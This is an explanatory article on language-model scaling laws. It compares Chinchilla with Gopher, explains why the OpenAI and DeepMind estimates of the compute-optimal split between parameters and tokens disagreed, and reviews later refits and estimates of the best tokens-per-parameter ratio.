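| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
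| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension from high-school exams) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla's gains were largest on tests that require factual knowledge or comprehension of a long passage. On common-sense tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, the two models scored nearly the same. A group of 73 forecasters had predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, and Chinchilla passed that figure fifteen months early.

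Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Neither model scored above 43 percent on any of these, and guessing would give 25 percent, so Gopher's leads may be partly noise. Gopher also beat Chinchilla on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It scored 83 percent to Chinchilla's 66 on detecting dark humor, 64 to 48 on interpreting ambiguous newspaper headlines ("crash blossoms"), and 58 to 47 on mathematical induction, and it led by 3 points on judging logical arguments. Hoffmann and colleagues do not explain these losses.

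The team also compared how well the models predict text, and reported a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The Gopher figure appears to be a mistake, because Rae and colleagues had reported 8.12 for Gopher on WikiText-103 and 7.75 on Curation Corpus, a collection of news summaries. If 8.12 is right, Chinchilla's advantage was larger than its developers reported.

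### What else differed between the two models

Gopher and Chinchilla differed in more than size and data, and most of the other changes favored Chinchilla. Perhaps the most serious difference was in numerical precision. To save memory, DeepMind had stored Gopher's parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When an update is small compared with the parameter, rounding can erase it. Rae and colleagues found afterwards that many of Gopher's parameters went many steps without changing, which left whole layers "stale" and hurt performance. For Chinchilla, the team kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters for the updates.

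Hoffmann and colleagues also replaced Adam, the algorithm that turns the computed slopes into updates, with AdamW, a variant that shrinks parameters in a separate step. In tests with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW trailed Adam for most of the run, overtook it about 80 percent of the way through and finished clearly ahead. They also trained models of 680 million parameters with each combination of algorithm and precision, and Chinchilla's setup clearly beat Gopher's. They had no comparable test at 70 or 280 billion parameters.

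The remaining changes look minor. Chinchilla's tokenizer no longer converts special characters such as superscripts into plain ones, which helps with mathematics and chemistry, but 94 percent of its vocabulary is the same as Gopher's. In the training mix, books rose from 27 to 30 percent and the main web collection fell from 48 to 45 percent. Chinchilla also used a higher learning rate and went through about nine times as many updates, partly because its batches were half the size.

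The loss formula predicts that the new split alone should lower the loss by roughly 0.06 nats per token. On the Common Crawl portion of the Pile, a public collection of test and training text, Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was 0.024 bits per byte, or around 0.07 nats per token, given that web text has about four bytes per token in DeepMind's tokenizer. The split could therefore account for most of the gain on ordinary web text, though neither figure is exact enough to rule out a real contribution from AdamW or the better numerical precision.

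Another possible problem is leakage, which happens when test material also appears in the training data. This was more likely for Chinchilla because it was trained on more text. Gopher's training covered a little over a quarter of the main web collection, while Chinchilla's covered all of it and repeated some. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged the problem for tests of text prediction and gave more weight to MMLU, BIG-bench and question answering, where they considered leakage less of a concern.

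That preference is open to question. Rae and colleagues had removed training documents that closely resembled WikiText-103, LAMBADA and Curation Corpus, but they had not done so for MMLU, BIG-bench or the Pile, which they regarded as newer than the dataset. They argued that many new tests were designed to resist leakage, with questions written by people and measures to keep them out of web crawls. But among the 19 parts of the Pile for which Hoffmann and colleagues report results, Chinchilla's margin over Gopher was widest on old books from Project Gutenberg, at 0.108 bits per byte. Chinchilla had processed the equivalent of 75 percent of DeepMind's book collection and Gopher about 14 percent. Either leakage or ordinary learning from more books would produce this pattern.

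These confounds don't undermine the small-scale results, because the models in each comparison shared a setup and differed mainly in size and amount of text. The large test adds evidence that the advantage holds at nearly 200 times the compute of the largest isoFLOP runs, but it doesn't show how many of the 7.6 points on MMLU came from the split between size and text. Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter of the compute and memory that Gopher needs to run.

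### Limits of the study

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at sizes in between. They trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost. Two runs can show that one split of compute between parameters and tokens is better than another, but not which split is best. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the best split according to the loss formula, might have done better still, but DeepMind did not report training one.

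The scaling runs also made less than one full pass over their data, so the rule assumes a steady supply of new text. Chinchilla itself repeated some text, since its 1.4 trillion training tokens included 1.24 passes over the main web collection and 3.4 over Wikipedia. The study did not test how much a repeated token is worth and left that question to later work.

Finally, the power laws may not be straight. When the researchers fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the lower envelope, the best model size grew more slowly at higher compute budgets. They ignored this bend in their main estimates and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. If so, developers should put even more of their compute into text than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

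## Why did the two studies disagree?

In 2022, DeepMind proposed an explanation for why its exponent for model size was 0.5 and OpenAI's was 0.73. Two papers in 2024 rejected most of that explanation and proposed others.

An exponent is the slope of a line on logarithmic axes. An error that affects small and large runs equally moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error can change the exponent from 0.5 to 0.73 only if it affects small and large runs differently.

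### The learning-rate schedule

A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly toward good values but then keeps them bouncing around those values. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which brings the loss down further. OpenAI's schedule covered about 131 billion tokens, so after 10 billion the rate was still above 98 percent of its peak. A run planned for 10 billion tokens would have ended with a low rate and a lower loss than Kaplan and colleagues measured at that point.

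Hoffmann and colleagues used a schedule that lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. If the schedule is 25 percent longer than the training run, the run ends with the rate at about 19 percent of the peak. The rate ends at 55 percent if the schedule is twice as long as the run, and at 91 percent if it is five times as long. Their tests showed a clearly higher loss when the schedule was more than 25 percent too long. This happened at both run lengths they tried, and on C4 as well as on the training text. The 2020 schedule was 13 times as long as a 10-billion-token run.

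According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the inflated losses led OpenAI to underrate training on fewer than 130 billion tokens, and this contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than data. They did not explain how it did so. If short runs look worse than they should, extra text ought to seem more valuable. The inflation favors the Kaplan rule only if it is strongest at small budgets. Small budgets would then seem to need more text than they do, so the amount needed would appear to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

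Kaplan and colleagues had tested learning-rate schedules and concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant". They tried cosine, linear, faster and slower decays on a model with 3 million parameters, and the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.05 nats. But they said this applied only to schedules with a warmup, in which the rate rises at the start, and a final decay to nearly zero. Their test compared finished runs, while their rule for splitting compute relied on unfinished ones, so the test does not contradict DeepMind's experiment. The variation between repeated runs was also more than twice the difference between the two rules at 10^21 operations, which is about 0.02 nats.

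The 2020 paper also warned that a short run might tolerate a higher learning rate, which the team had not tried for runs that stopped before convergence. Since the paper recommended stopping early, the warning applied to the runs that determined the rule.

### The parameters left out of the count

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the disagreement to the way OpenAI counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the embeddings. Models of different depths then fell on a single curve, whereas loss had seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as model size when embeddings were included. Leaving them out made it easier to predict loss from size, but it distorted the estimate of how best to split compute between model size and training data.

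If a transformer keeps its proportions as it grows, the parameters in its layers increase with the cube of its width, but the embeddings increase only in proportion to the width. With N as the number of non-embedding parameters, Pearce and Song write the total as

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" estimates a model's embedding parameters from its non-embedding parameters, using a constant fitted to the model sizes in the Chinchilla study. By this estimate, a small model with a million non-embedding parameters has another 4.7 million in its embeddings. OpenAI's method leaves out embeddings, so it would count only 17 percent of the total. A large model with a billion non-embedding parameters has another 47 million in its embeddings, and the method would count 95 percent.

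Suppose that the Chinchilla formula is right about total parameters, and a researcher measures both size and compute without embeddings. With compute fixed, making the small model one percent larger by this measure means training it on one percent fewer tokens. But its total parameter count rises by only 0.45 percent, because the embeddings grow more slowly than the rest. Enlarging the model therefore looks like a poor use of compute, and the apparent optimum moves toward much more text. For the large model, the total rises by 0.97 percent, so the measure causes hardly any distortion.

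The effect on the token counts is large. This table applies the derivation in Pearce and Song to the two models, with constants from Epoch AI's later refit of the Chinchilla formula:

| | Small model | Large model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedding parameters | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| Total parameters | 5.7 million | 1.05 billion | 182-fold |
| Best number of tokens, embeddings counted | 168 million | 23.7 billion | 141-fold |
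| Best number of tokens, embeddings left out | 1.5 billion | 25.8 billion | 17-fold |

The same underlying law produces both results, depending on whether the embeddings are counted. Counting them gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size, so parameters and tokens grow at similar rates. The exponent rises to 0.71 when they are left out, because the model then seems to grow a thousandfold while the text grows only 17-fold.

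Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across the whole range of the 2020 study, from 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters. The fitted exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's. However, the relationship they derived is a curve. With Epoch AI's constants, its slope is about 0.76 for the tiniest models, rises above 0.8 between one and ten million parameters, and falls toward 0.51 for large models. A straight line fits the small models tolerably well but greatly overestimates the best model size when extended to GPT-3's compute budget. The same approach roughly reproduces OpenAI's exponent for how fast the loss falls with compute, giving 0.066 to 0.069 compared with OpenAI's 0.057.

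The smallest models used to fit the Chinchilla formula had about 70 million parameters, and nobody had shown that the formula holds for a model with only 790 parameters, as the simulation assumes. Pearce and Song therefore trained five small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on a collection of books. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

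They also compared learning-rate schedules on these models, counting all parameters. One cosine run per model size, similar to OpenAI's procedure, gave an exponent of 0.46. Six cosine runs of different lengths per size, similar to DeepMind's, gave 0.49, and so did a well-chosen constant rate. Switching from OpenAI's procedure to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, but it should have fallen if DeepMind's explanation were right. These models were tiny and had a context length of only 16 tokens, so the result needed confirmation at a larger scale.

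### Removing the errors one at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, explained the disagreement by reproducing OpenAI's result and then correcting the method step by step. They analyzed more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Their datasets were OpenWebText2, which resembles OpenAI's WebText2, and RefinedWeb, which comes from Common Crawl.

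Porian and colleagues started from an exponent of 0.88, the value OpenAI's runs gave directly, with the same batch size for every model. Kaplan and colleagues had arrived at 0.73 by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with a smaller batch. Porian and colleagues first copied OpenAI's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters, and came close to 0.88 on both datasets.

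| Experiment | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer included in compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest correction concerns the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up an embedding at the input takes almost no compute, but this final step is a large matrix multiplication. OpenAI left it out of its compute estimates, perhaps because its models used the same table for both steps. The omission excludes 94 percent of the parameters used in the arithmetic in the smallest of the 16 models, and 8 percent in the largest. This is almost the same mistake that Pearce and Song identified, described in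 terms of compute.

Correcting the warmup lowered the exponent by another 0.1. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, a sixteenth of the length of that warmup. Small models therefore had to train for far longer than was efficient to get past the warmup, which made it look as if small budgets needed a lot of text. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters. In a separate check, they trained a model of 108 million parameters on 2.1 billion tokens. A warmup of 1.7 billion tokens, close to OpenAI's, left the loss 0.05 nats higher than their shorter warmup did.

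They then matched the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, as DeepMind had, and the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. The best runs at these budgets never exceeded 10 billion tokens, so under OpenAI's schedule almost all of them had trained at close to the full rate. Adding the decay lowered the loss of every run, and by more at larger budgets, but it barely changed which model size was best. DeepMind was right that a mismatched schedule produces worse models, but this was not the main reason the exponents differed.

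The last correction was to tune the training settings. With OpenAI's batch size, a small model trained on 100 million tokens would get only about 190 updates. Porian and colleagues ran 642 trials on small models to find good values for the learning rate, the batch size, and a setting that controls how long the optimizer averages over past gradients, then extrapolated the results to larger models. The best batch size grew from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. With these settings and a constant learning rate after warmup, the RefinedWeb exponent was 0.50, and the predicted model size at Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

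The uncounted layer, the long warmup and the large batches all made the best number of tokens look too high, especially at small budgets. With OpenAI's method, the best number of tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb ranged from 1,536 at small budgets to 8 at large ones. After the corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16.

To explain the published exponent of 0.73, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but put back the long warmup and the uncounted last layer, and got 0.72. OpenAI's adjustment for batch size had apparently corrected much of the tuning problem, leaving the other two errors in the Kaplan rule.

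The exact figures are uncertain. The trials used 20 tokens per parameter for every model, which could have favored the Chinchilla answer from the start. Porian and colleagues estimated that ideal tuning would change the exponent by less than 0.032 and move it further from OpenAI's. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) object in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, that each scaling law rests on just 16 training runs and on losses interpolated between checkpoints. But the results from the two datasets agree to within 0.03 at every step, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be an accident.

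### How far the explanations conflict

Pearce and Song worked independently of Porian and colleagues, but both teams trace much of the error to the uncounted vocabulary parameters, which mattered because the models were small. Both also reproduce an exponent near 0.5 without any learning-rate decay.

The two studies disagree about how much of the result comes from the way parameters were counted. In the simulations, the counting accounts for all of the 0.73 exponent and slightly more, which leaves nothing for the warmup to explain. Porian and colleagues found that the warmup mattered too. Part of the difference comes from the range of sizes, because the simulated models go down to 790 parameters, and embeddings make up most of the parameters in the smallest ones. The simulation also applies a formula to models far smaller than those used to fit it. The estimates from Porian and colleagues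 are probably the better guide, since they come from training runs at roughly the scale of OpenAI's.

DeepMind's explanation is more accurate if "schedule" includes the warmup as well as the decay. Using one schedule for runs of every length did bias the result, mainly through the 3,000-step warmup. Hoffmann and colleagues were also right to point to the small size of OpenAI's models, since all the later explanations depend on it.

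The training text could be another cause. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and suggested that higher-quality text favors larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek trained on some of it more than once. Even if DeepSeek's figure is right, the training text would explain only a third of the gap between 0.5 and 0.73.

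Researchers still give different explanations. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to compute counting, warmup and tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) attributes it to OpenAI's use of early training results rather than results from converged runs. This second explanation cannot be complete, because DeepMind's runs also stopped well short of convergence.

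Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, counting the parameters in six different ways, and every count gave a reasonable law. Tuning mattered far more. With 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not reliably estimate a law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. However, they judged each law by how well it predicted the loss of larger models, and a law can predict loss well but still give the wrong split of compute between model size and training data. OpenAI left embeddings out of its parameter count because its loss predictions were cleaner without them.

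### Whether OpenAI could have found the error in 2020

OpenAI had enough computing power in 2020 to run the experiments that Porian and colleagues ran later. Their entire project, including failed settings and the second dataset, used about 3 × 10^21 operations. This was two and a half times the compute needed to train OpenAI's largest 2020 model for the default length, and about one percent of the compute for GPT-3. The final experiment on each dataset took only 1.5 × 10^20 operations, and the tuning trials took another 2 × 10^20.

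Some of the evidence was already in the 2020 paper. One of its tables lists the operations needed for the last layer but leaves them out of the total. One of the small models had two layers and a width of 128, and by the table's formulas, its last layer needed 16 times as many operations per token as everything Kaplan and colleagues counted. Their plot of the best number of training steps also shows that for many compute budgets, the optimum was close to or below 3,000, the length of the warmup. They had noticed that their batches were too large for efficient training and adjusted for it, so they knew that the settings could bias the split.

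OpenAI had enough compute to compare the two rules directly, using the two runs in DeepMind's small-scale test, but might have dismissed the result. The expected gap of about 0.02 nats is no larger than the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues reported. An isoFLOP analysis would have been more convincing if the compute count included the last layer.

The quality of the fit did not reveal the error. When Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's method on RefinedWeb, a straight line explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the best model size, compared with 99.7 percent for the fit that gave the corrected exponent of 0.50. They also knew which result they were trying to reach, so they could keep looking for errors until they reached it. OpenAI had no rival estimate of the compute-optimal split for language models in 2020. A researcher who corrected only the last layer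 would still have found an exponent of about 0.7 and might have taken it as confirmation.

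## Has the Chinchilla result held up?

Hoffmann and colleagues claimed that, as compute increases, model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, and that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. People often conflate these claims, but either could be wrong without the other, because the first depends on the exponents and the second mainly on a fitted constant. Studies since 2022 have largely confirmed equal growth. They agree less about the ratio, and most put it between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter.

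### Correcting the third estimate

DeepMind's third method, which used a formula for the loss, had given a much smaller recommended model size than the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues traced the disagreement to mistakes in how DeepMind had fitted the formula.

The researchers, at Epoch AI, worked from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. They converted it to a format that stores the coordinates and color of every point. The coordinates gave each run's model size and compute, and the color gave its loss, to within about 0.01 nats because the color scale had only 256 shades. In this way they recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs. They set aside five with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240:

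L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

With these constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the number of tokens as C^0.49. For Gopher's compute budget, the best allocation is 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to what Chinchilla used. The original fit implied 60 to 70 tokens per parameter at about this scale.

Rounding caused part of the problem. DeepMind's paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but comments left in the paper's source file give 0.2849. For a training run of 100 billion tokens, the rounded figure makes the data term 13 percent too large, or about 0.04 nats. The unrounded constants fit the recovered losses much better, but still clearly worse than the new constants do.

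The rest came from the software that searched for the constants. DeepMind had set the software to minimize the average mismatch over all the runs, when it should have minimized the sum. Averaging made the numbers so small that the search met its stopping rule before it reached the best values. Borgeaud, one of DeepMind's lead authors, later confirmed this.

The early stopping also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported such a narrow interval for the model-size exponent in 2022, from 0.454 to 0.455. They had estimated it by refitting the formula to random resamples of their runs and seeing how much the exponent varied. It hardly varied because the search stopped almost where it started each time. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate an interval about 50 times wider, and they estimate that DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify an interval as narrow as the one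 it reported.

The correction supported the Chinchilla rule, since all three methods now agree, but it was a problem for people who had used the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of running costs and carbon emissions that relied on them, along with several of Epoch AI's own forecasts.

The refit also makes Chinchilla's lead over Gopher harder to explain. The original constants could account for most of the gain of around 0.07 nats on ordinary web text, but the refitted ones predict only 0.026. More of the lead may therefore have come from Chinchilla's better optimizer and numerical precision than the original formula suggested. But neither prediction is very reliable, because Gopher used more than 40 times as much compute as the largest recovered run.

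The new exponents depend somewhat on which runs go into the fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues included the five unusual runs, the data exponent rose from 0.37 to 0.45. Their table still lists 0.512 as the exponent for model size, but the constants beside it give 0.57. Czech and colleagues used several fitting methods on the 217 recovered runs below 10^21 operations and got 0.56 to 0.57. On those figures, models should grow slightly faster than their training text, but the difference is much smaller than under the Kaplan rule, which has an exponent of 0.73.

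### Errors in the parameter counts

DeepMind's paper lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, and none matched the reported counts. The differences averaged 7 percent and reached 15 percent. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the standard four reproduced 44 of the 50 counts. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever set of counts they used.

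They then deliberately distorted the counts to see how large an error the result could withstand. When they multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio changed but was still the same at every budget, because the coefficient A absorbs the factor. Random noise raised the ratio and made it less certain.

Two other distortions did affect the trend. One stretched or compressed the range of model sizes, and the other added or subtracted the same number of parameters for every model. Subtracting 40 million parameters gave an exponent α of 0.20 in the loss formula, and adding 40 million gave 0.48. If the data exponent stays at its refitted value, the best model size would grow as C^0.65 in the first case and as C^0.43 in the second.

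Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can keep relying on Chinchilla. That seems fair for any mistake DeepMind is likely to have made, since an error of 40 million parameters would be nearly as large as its smallest model. But leaving out the embeddings, the error behind much of the Kaplan rule, has much the same effect as subtracting a constant. Their tests also reuse the runs that Epoch AI recovered, so they cannot show whether the rule holds for other training text or model designs.

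### The shape of the formula

Two recent studies find that the Chinchilla formula, which treats the effects of model size and text as independent, is wrong in detail.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network and a kernel regression, which can fit almost any smooth surface. They fitted each method to four fifths of the recovered DeepMind runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. The new methods had little more than half the formula's squared error on the test runs. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the data exponent mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the formula has a single value for all sizes.

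The neural network nevertheless gave almost the same result, with the best model size growing as C^0.48 and the best number of tokens as C^0.50. This is good evidence for equal growth, because the result no longer depends on the formula. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens, and again found nearly equal exponents when they counted the embeddings. When they excluded the embeddings, the exponent for model size was 0.74.

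At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula's errors are largest for models with very little or very much text for their size. They measured how the benefit of extra parameters changes as the amount of text increases. Under the Chinchilla formula it should not change, but in their data it grew. They therefore raised the sum of the two shortfalls to a power k:

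L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

When k is one, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is less than one, extra text helps a large model more than a small one. On Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs, the best value of k was 0.41. The average error for models larger than any used in the fit fell from 1.5 to 0.5 percent.

DeepMind's own runs gave a k of 0.77, and the new formula was about as accurate as the old one on those runs. Videau and colleagues suspect differences in training settings explain part of the contrast between datasets.

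The power k has no direct effect on the best split, because whatever minimizes the sum inside the brackets also minimizes the sum raised to a power. But fitting k changes the other constants, which changes the best split. For Farseer, the new constants imply that the best model size grows as C^0.55, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls as budgets increase. For a set of 134 runs that Meta trained itself, the exponent is 0.46 and the ratio rises. Both exponents are within 0.05 of one half.

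### Exponents from other laboratories

Laboratories that ran their own experiments have mostly reported results similar to Chinchilla's. Google found roughly equal growth in model size and training tokens for PaLM 2, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Czech and colleagues collected exponents published by other groups. DeepSeek's exponent for model size was 0.45 on an early version of its training data, 0.52 on a later version and 0.58 on OpenWebText2. For Llama 3, Meta reported an exponent of 0.537 for tokens, which leaves 0.463 for model size. The Allen Institute for AI got 0.46 for the transformers in its OLMo family, and a study of xLSTM, an alternative architecture, reported 0.58 for its comparison transformers.

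For ordinary language models, the exponent for model size runs from about 0.45 to 0.58. If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at some budget, and the budget grows a thousandfold, the ratio doubles to 40 with an exponent of 0.45 and falls to about 7 with 0.58. Under the Kaplan rule it would fall to less than 1. The evidence therefore fits the claim that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, but a constant ratio is only an approximation.

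Larger departures appear when the data or the method is very different. The same collection includes an exponent of 0.78 for a model of protein sequences and 0.37 for images. Barkeshli and colleagues found 0.42 for small language models using maximal update parameterization, a different scheme for setting initial values and learning rates. They describe this result as preliminary, and the models had only two or four layers, so it would need testing at larger scale before anyone changed a training plan because of it.

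### How many tokens per parameter?

The ratio is harder to measure than the exponents because small errors in the fitted coefficients change it a lot. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of transformers fix both exponents in the loss formula at one third, whatever the training text. If so, the best ratio is the same at every budget. It equals the data coefficient divided by the model coefficient, all cubed, and the cubing magnifies errors in the coefficients.

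They find from the recovered DeepMind runs that the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the number of tokens as C^0.49, which agrees well with everyone else's results. Their main fit, which treats the network's width and depth separately, gives a ratio of 36. They also report a simpler fit to the same runs that uses only the total parameter count, and its coefficients imply a ratio of 24. The two results differ by only 15 percent before cubing.

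The Farseer runs produce an even wider spread. Liu and Gore get a ratio of 21 from them. The constants that Videau and colleagues fitted for their own formula give roughly 90 at a budget of 10^21 operations, falling to between 30 and 40 at 2 × 10^25. When they fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to the same data, they got about 380 at the larger budget. They also estimated the slopes of the loss directly from the data. This gave a ratio between 20 and 40 at that budget, which supports their formula over Chinchilla's.

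| Estimate | Training runs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | DeepMind | about 20 |
| Liu and Gore, simpler fit | DeepMind | 24 |
| Liu and Gore, main fit | DeepMind | 36 |
| Liu and Gore | Farseer | 21 |
| Videau and colleagues | Farseer | about 90 at 10^21 operations, 30 to 40 at 2 × 10^25 |
| Liu and Gore | Pythia, a family of eight open models | 60, give or take 38 |
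| Porian and colleagues | RefinedWeb | 14 to 16 |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | two newer web collections | 10 to 12 |

The last row comes from one of the larger independent tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained more than 500 models, with up to 6.6 billion parameters, on 11 datasets made by filtering two web collections in different ways. The best ratio was about half of DeepMind's. It showed no clear trend between 10^19 and 10^22 operations, and the filtering method made little difference. The results therefore support a constant ratio, but one lower than 20.

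Some of the variation is probably real. DeepSeek suggests that better text favors larger models, which would fit the low ratios for recent, heavily cleaned web collections. Batch size may also matter. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's high ratio is partly due to the large fixed batches its developers used.

The amount of text in a token also varies between tokenizers. The Llama 3 tokenizer, which Meta used for its 134 runs, has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, about four times as many as DeepMind's, so each token tends to cover more text. To account for this, *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures training data in bytes and treats the number of bytes per token as a separate variable.

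Other differences come from how researchers choose and fit their runs. Czech and colleagues found errors in parabola fits that are hard to avoid by changing the range of model sizes. A wide range increases the error caused by a lopsided loss curve, while a narrow range increases the error caused by sizes that aren't centered on the optimum.

To see how much this matters, they extracted data from a published figure on the runs Meta had used to plan Llama 3. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the parabola method gave a token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. More tokens at a fixed budget mean a smaller model, so the ratio of tokens to parameters was about 2.6 times as high. After they removed the off-center and nearly flat data, the two methods almost agreed.

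Many other scaling studies cover too few ratios of tokens to parameters to help settle which is best. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, the losses due to limited size and limited data shrink together as models grow, so a fit can't reliably separate them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem and applies it to 24 published sets of runs. Thirteen failed, although most missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. DeepMind's runs passed easily because they ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter.

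Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models to test whether the choice of runs matters in practice. Sets of runs that did not follow fixed ratios gave better predictions for new models in 97 percent of comparisons. Their models had at most 77 million parameters, but the argument is geometric and doesn't depend on scale. This is a reason to give DeepMind's old data more weight than data from some newer studies with larger models.

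Even DeepMind's data leave the best ratio uncertain at today's compute budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that their fit to those data is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 operations or more. For the smaller budgets that researchers have tested directly, most estimates fall between 10 and 40, and 20 is a reasonable middle value with no special standing.

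The uncertainty has lasted partly because it does developers little harm. Near the best split, the loss hardly changes when a model is somewhat too large or too small. The refitted formula implies that a developer with Gopher's budget who chose half or twice the best ratio would need only about 4 percent more compute to reach the same loss, and one who was off by a factor of four would need about 18 percent more. Czech and colleagues estimate that the error in the Llama 3 fit would waste 6.5 percent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

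GPT-3, with 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Gopher, with 1.1, fall below even the widest of these ranges. Both had too little text for their size whether the best ratio is 10, 20 or 40, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on which figure is right.

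## How much data did GPT-3 and its successors leave unused, and what did it cost them?

For the compute used to train GPT-3, the Chinchilla rule recommends about 51 billion parameters and 1.0 trillion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so the model was 3.4 times too large and was trained on less than a third of the recommended text. Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were further from the best split between parameters and tokens. These gaps wasted less compute than their size suggests. According to the refitted loss formula, a better split would have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the compute, Gopher's with half and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third.

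### Same compute or same size

There are two ways to count the unused text, and they give very different answers. One keeps training compute fixed. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size for C operations is √(C/120) parameters. For GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 operations, that gives 51 billion parameters and 1.02 trillion tokens.

The other comparison keeps the model size fixed and lets the compute budget grow. Hoffmann and colleagues list the amounts of text and compute at which each model size becomes the best choice. By their envelope method, a model with 175 billion parameters needs 3.7 trillion tokens and 3.85 × 10^24 operations, each about 12 times what GPT-3 used.

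| Model | Best split of the same compute | Tokens, as a multiple of those used | Tokens needed at the same size | Tokens and compute, as a multiple of those used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 51 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens | 3.4 | 3.7 trillion | 12 |
| Gopher | 65 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 4.3 | 5.9 trillion | 20 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 85 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 6.3 | about 11 trillion | about 40 |

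GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters was about 12 times too low, but 3.4 times as much text would have corrected it at the same compute. With compute fixed, training on more text requires a proportionally smaller model, so the ratio rises by roughly the square of the increase in text.

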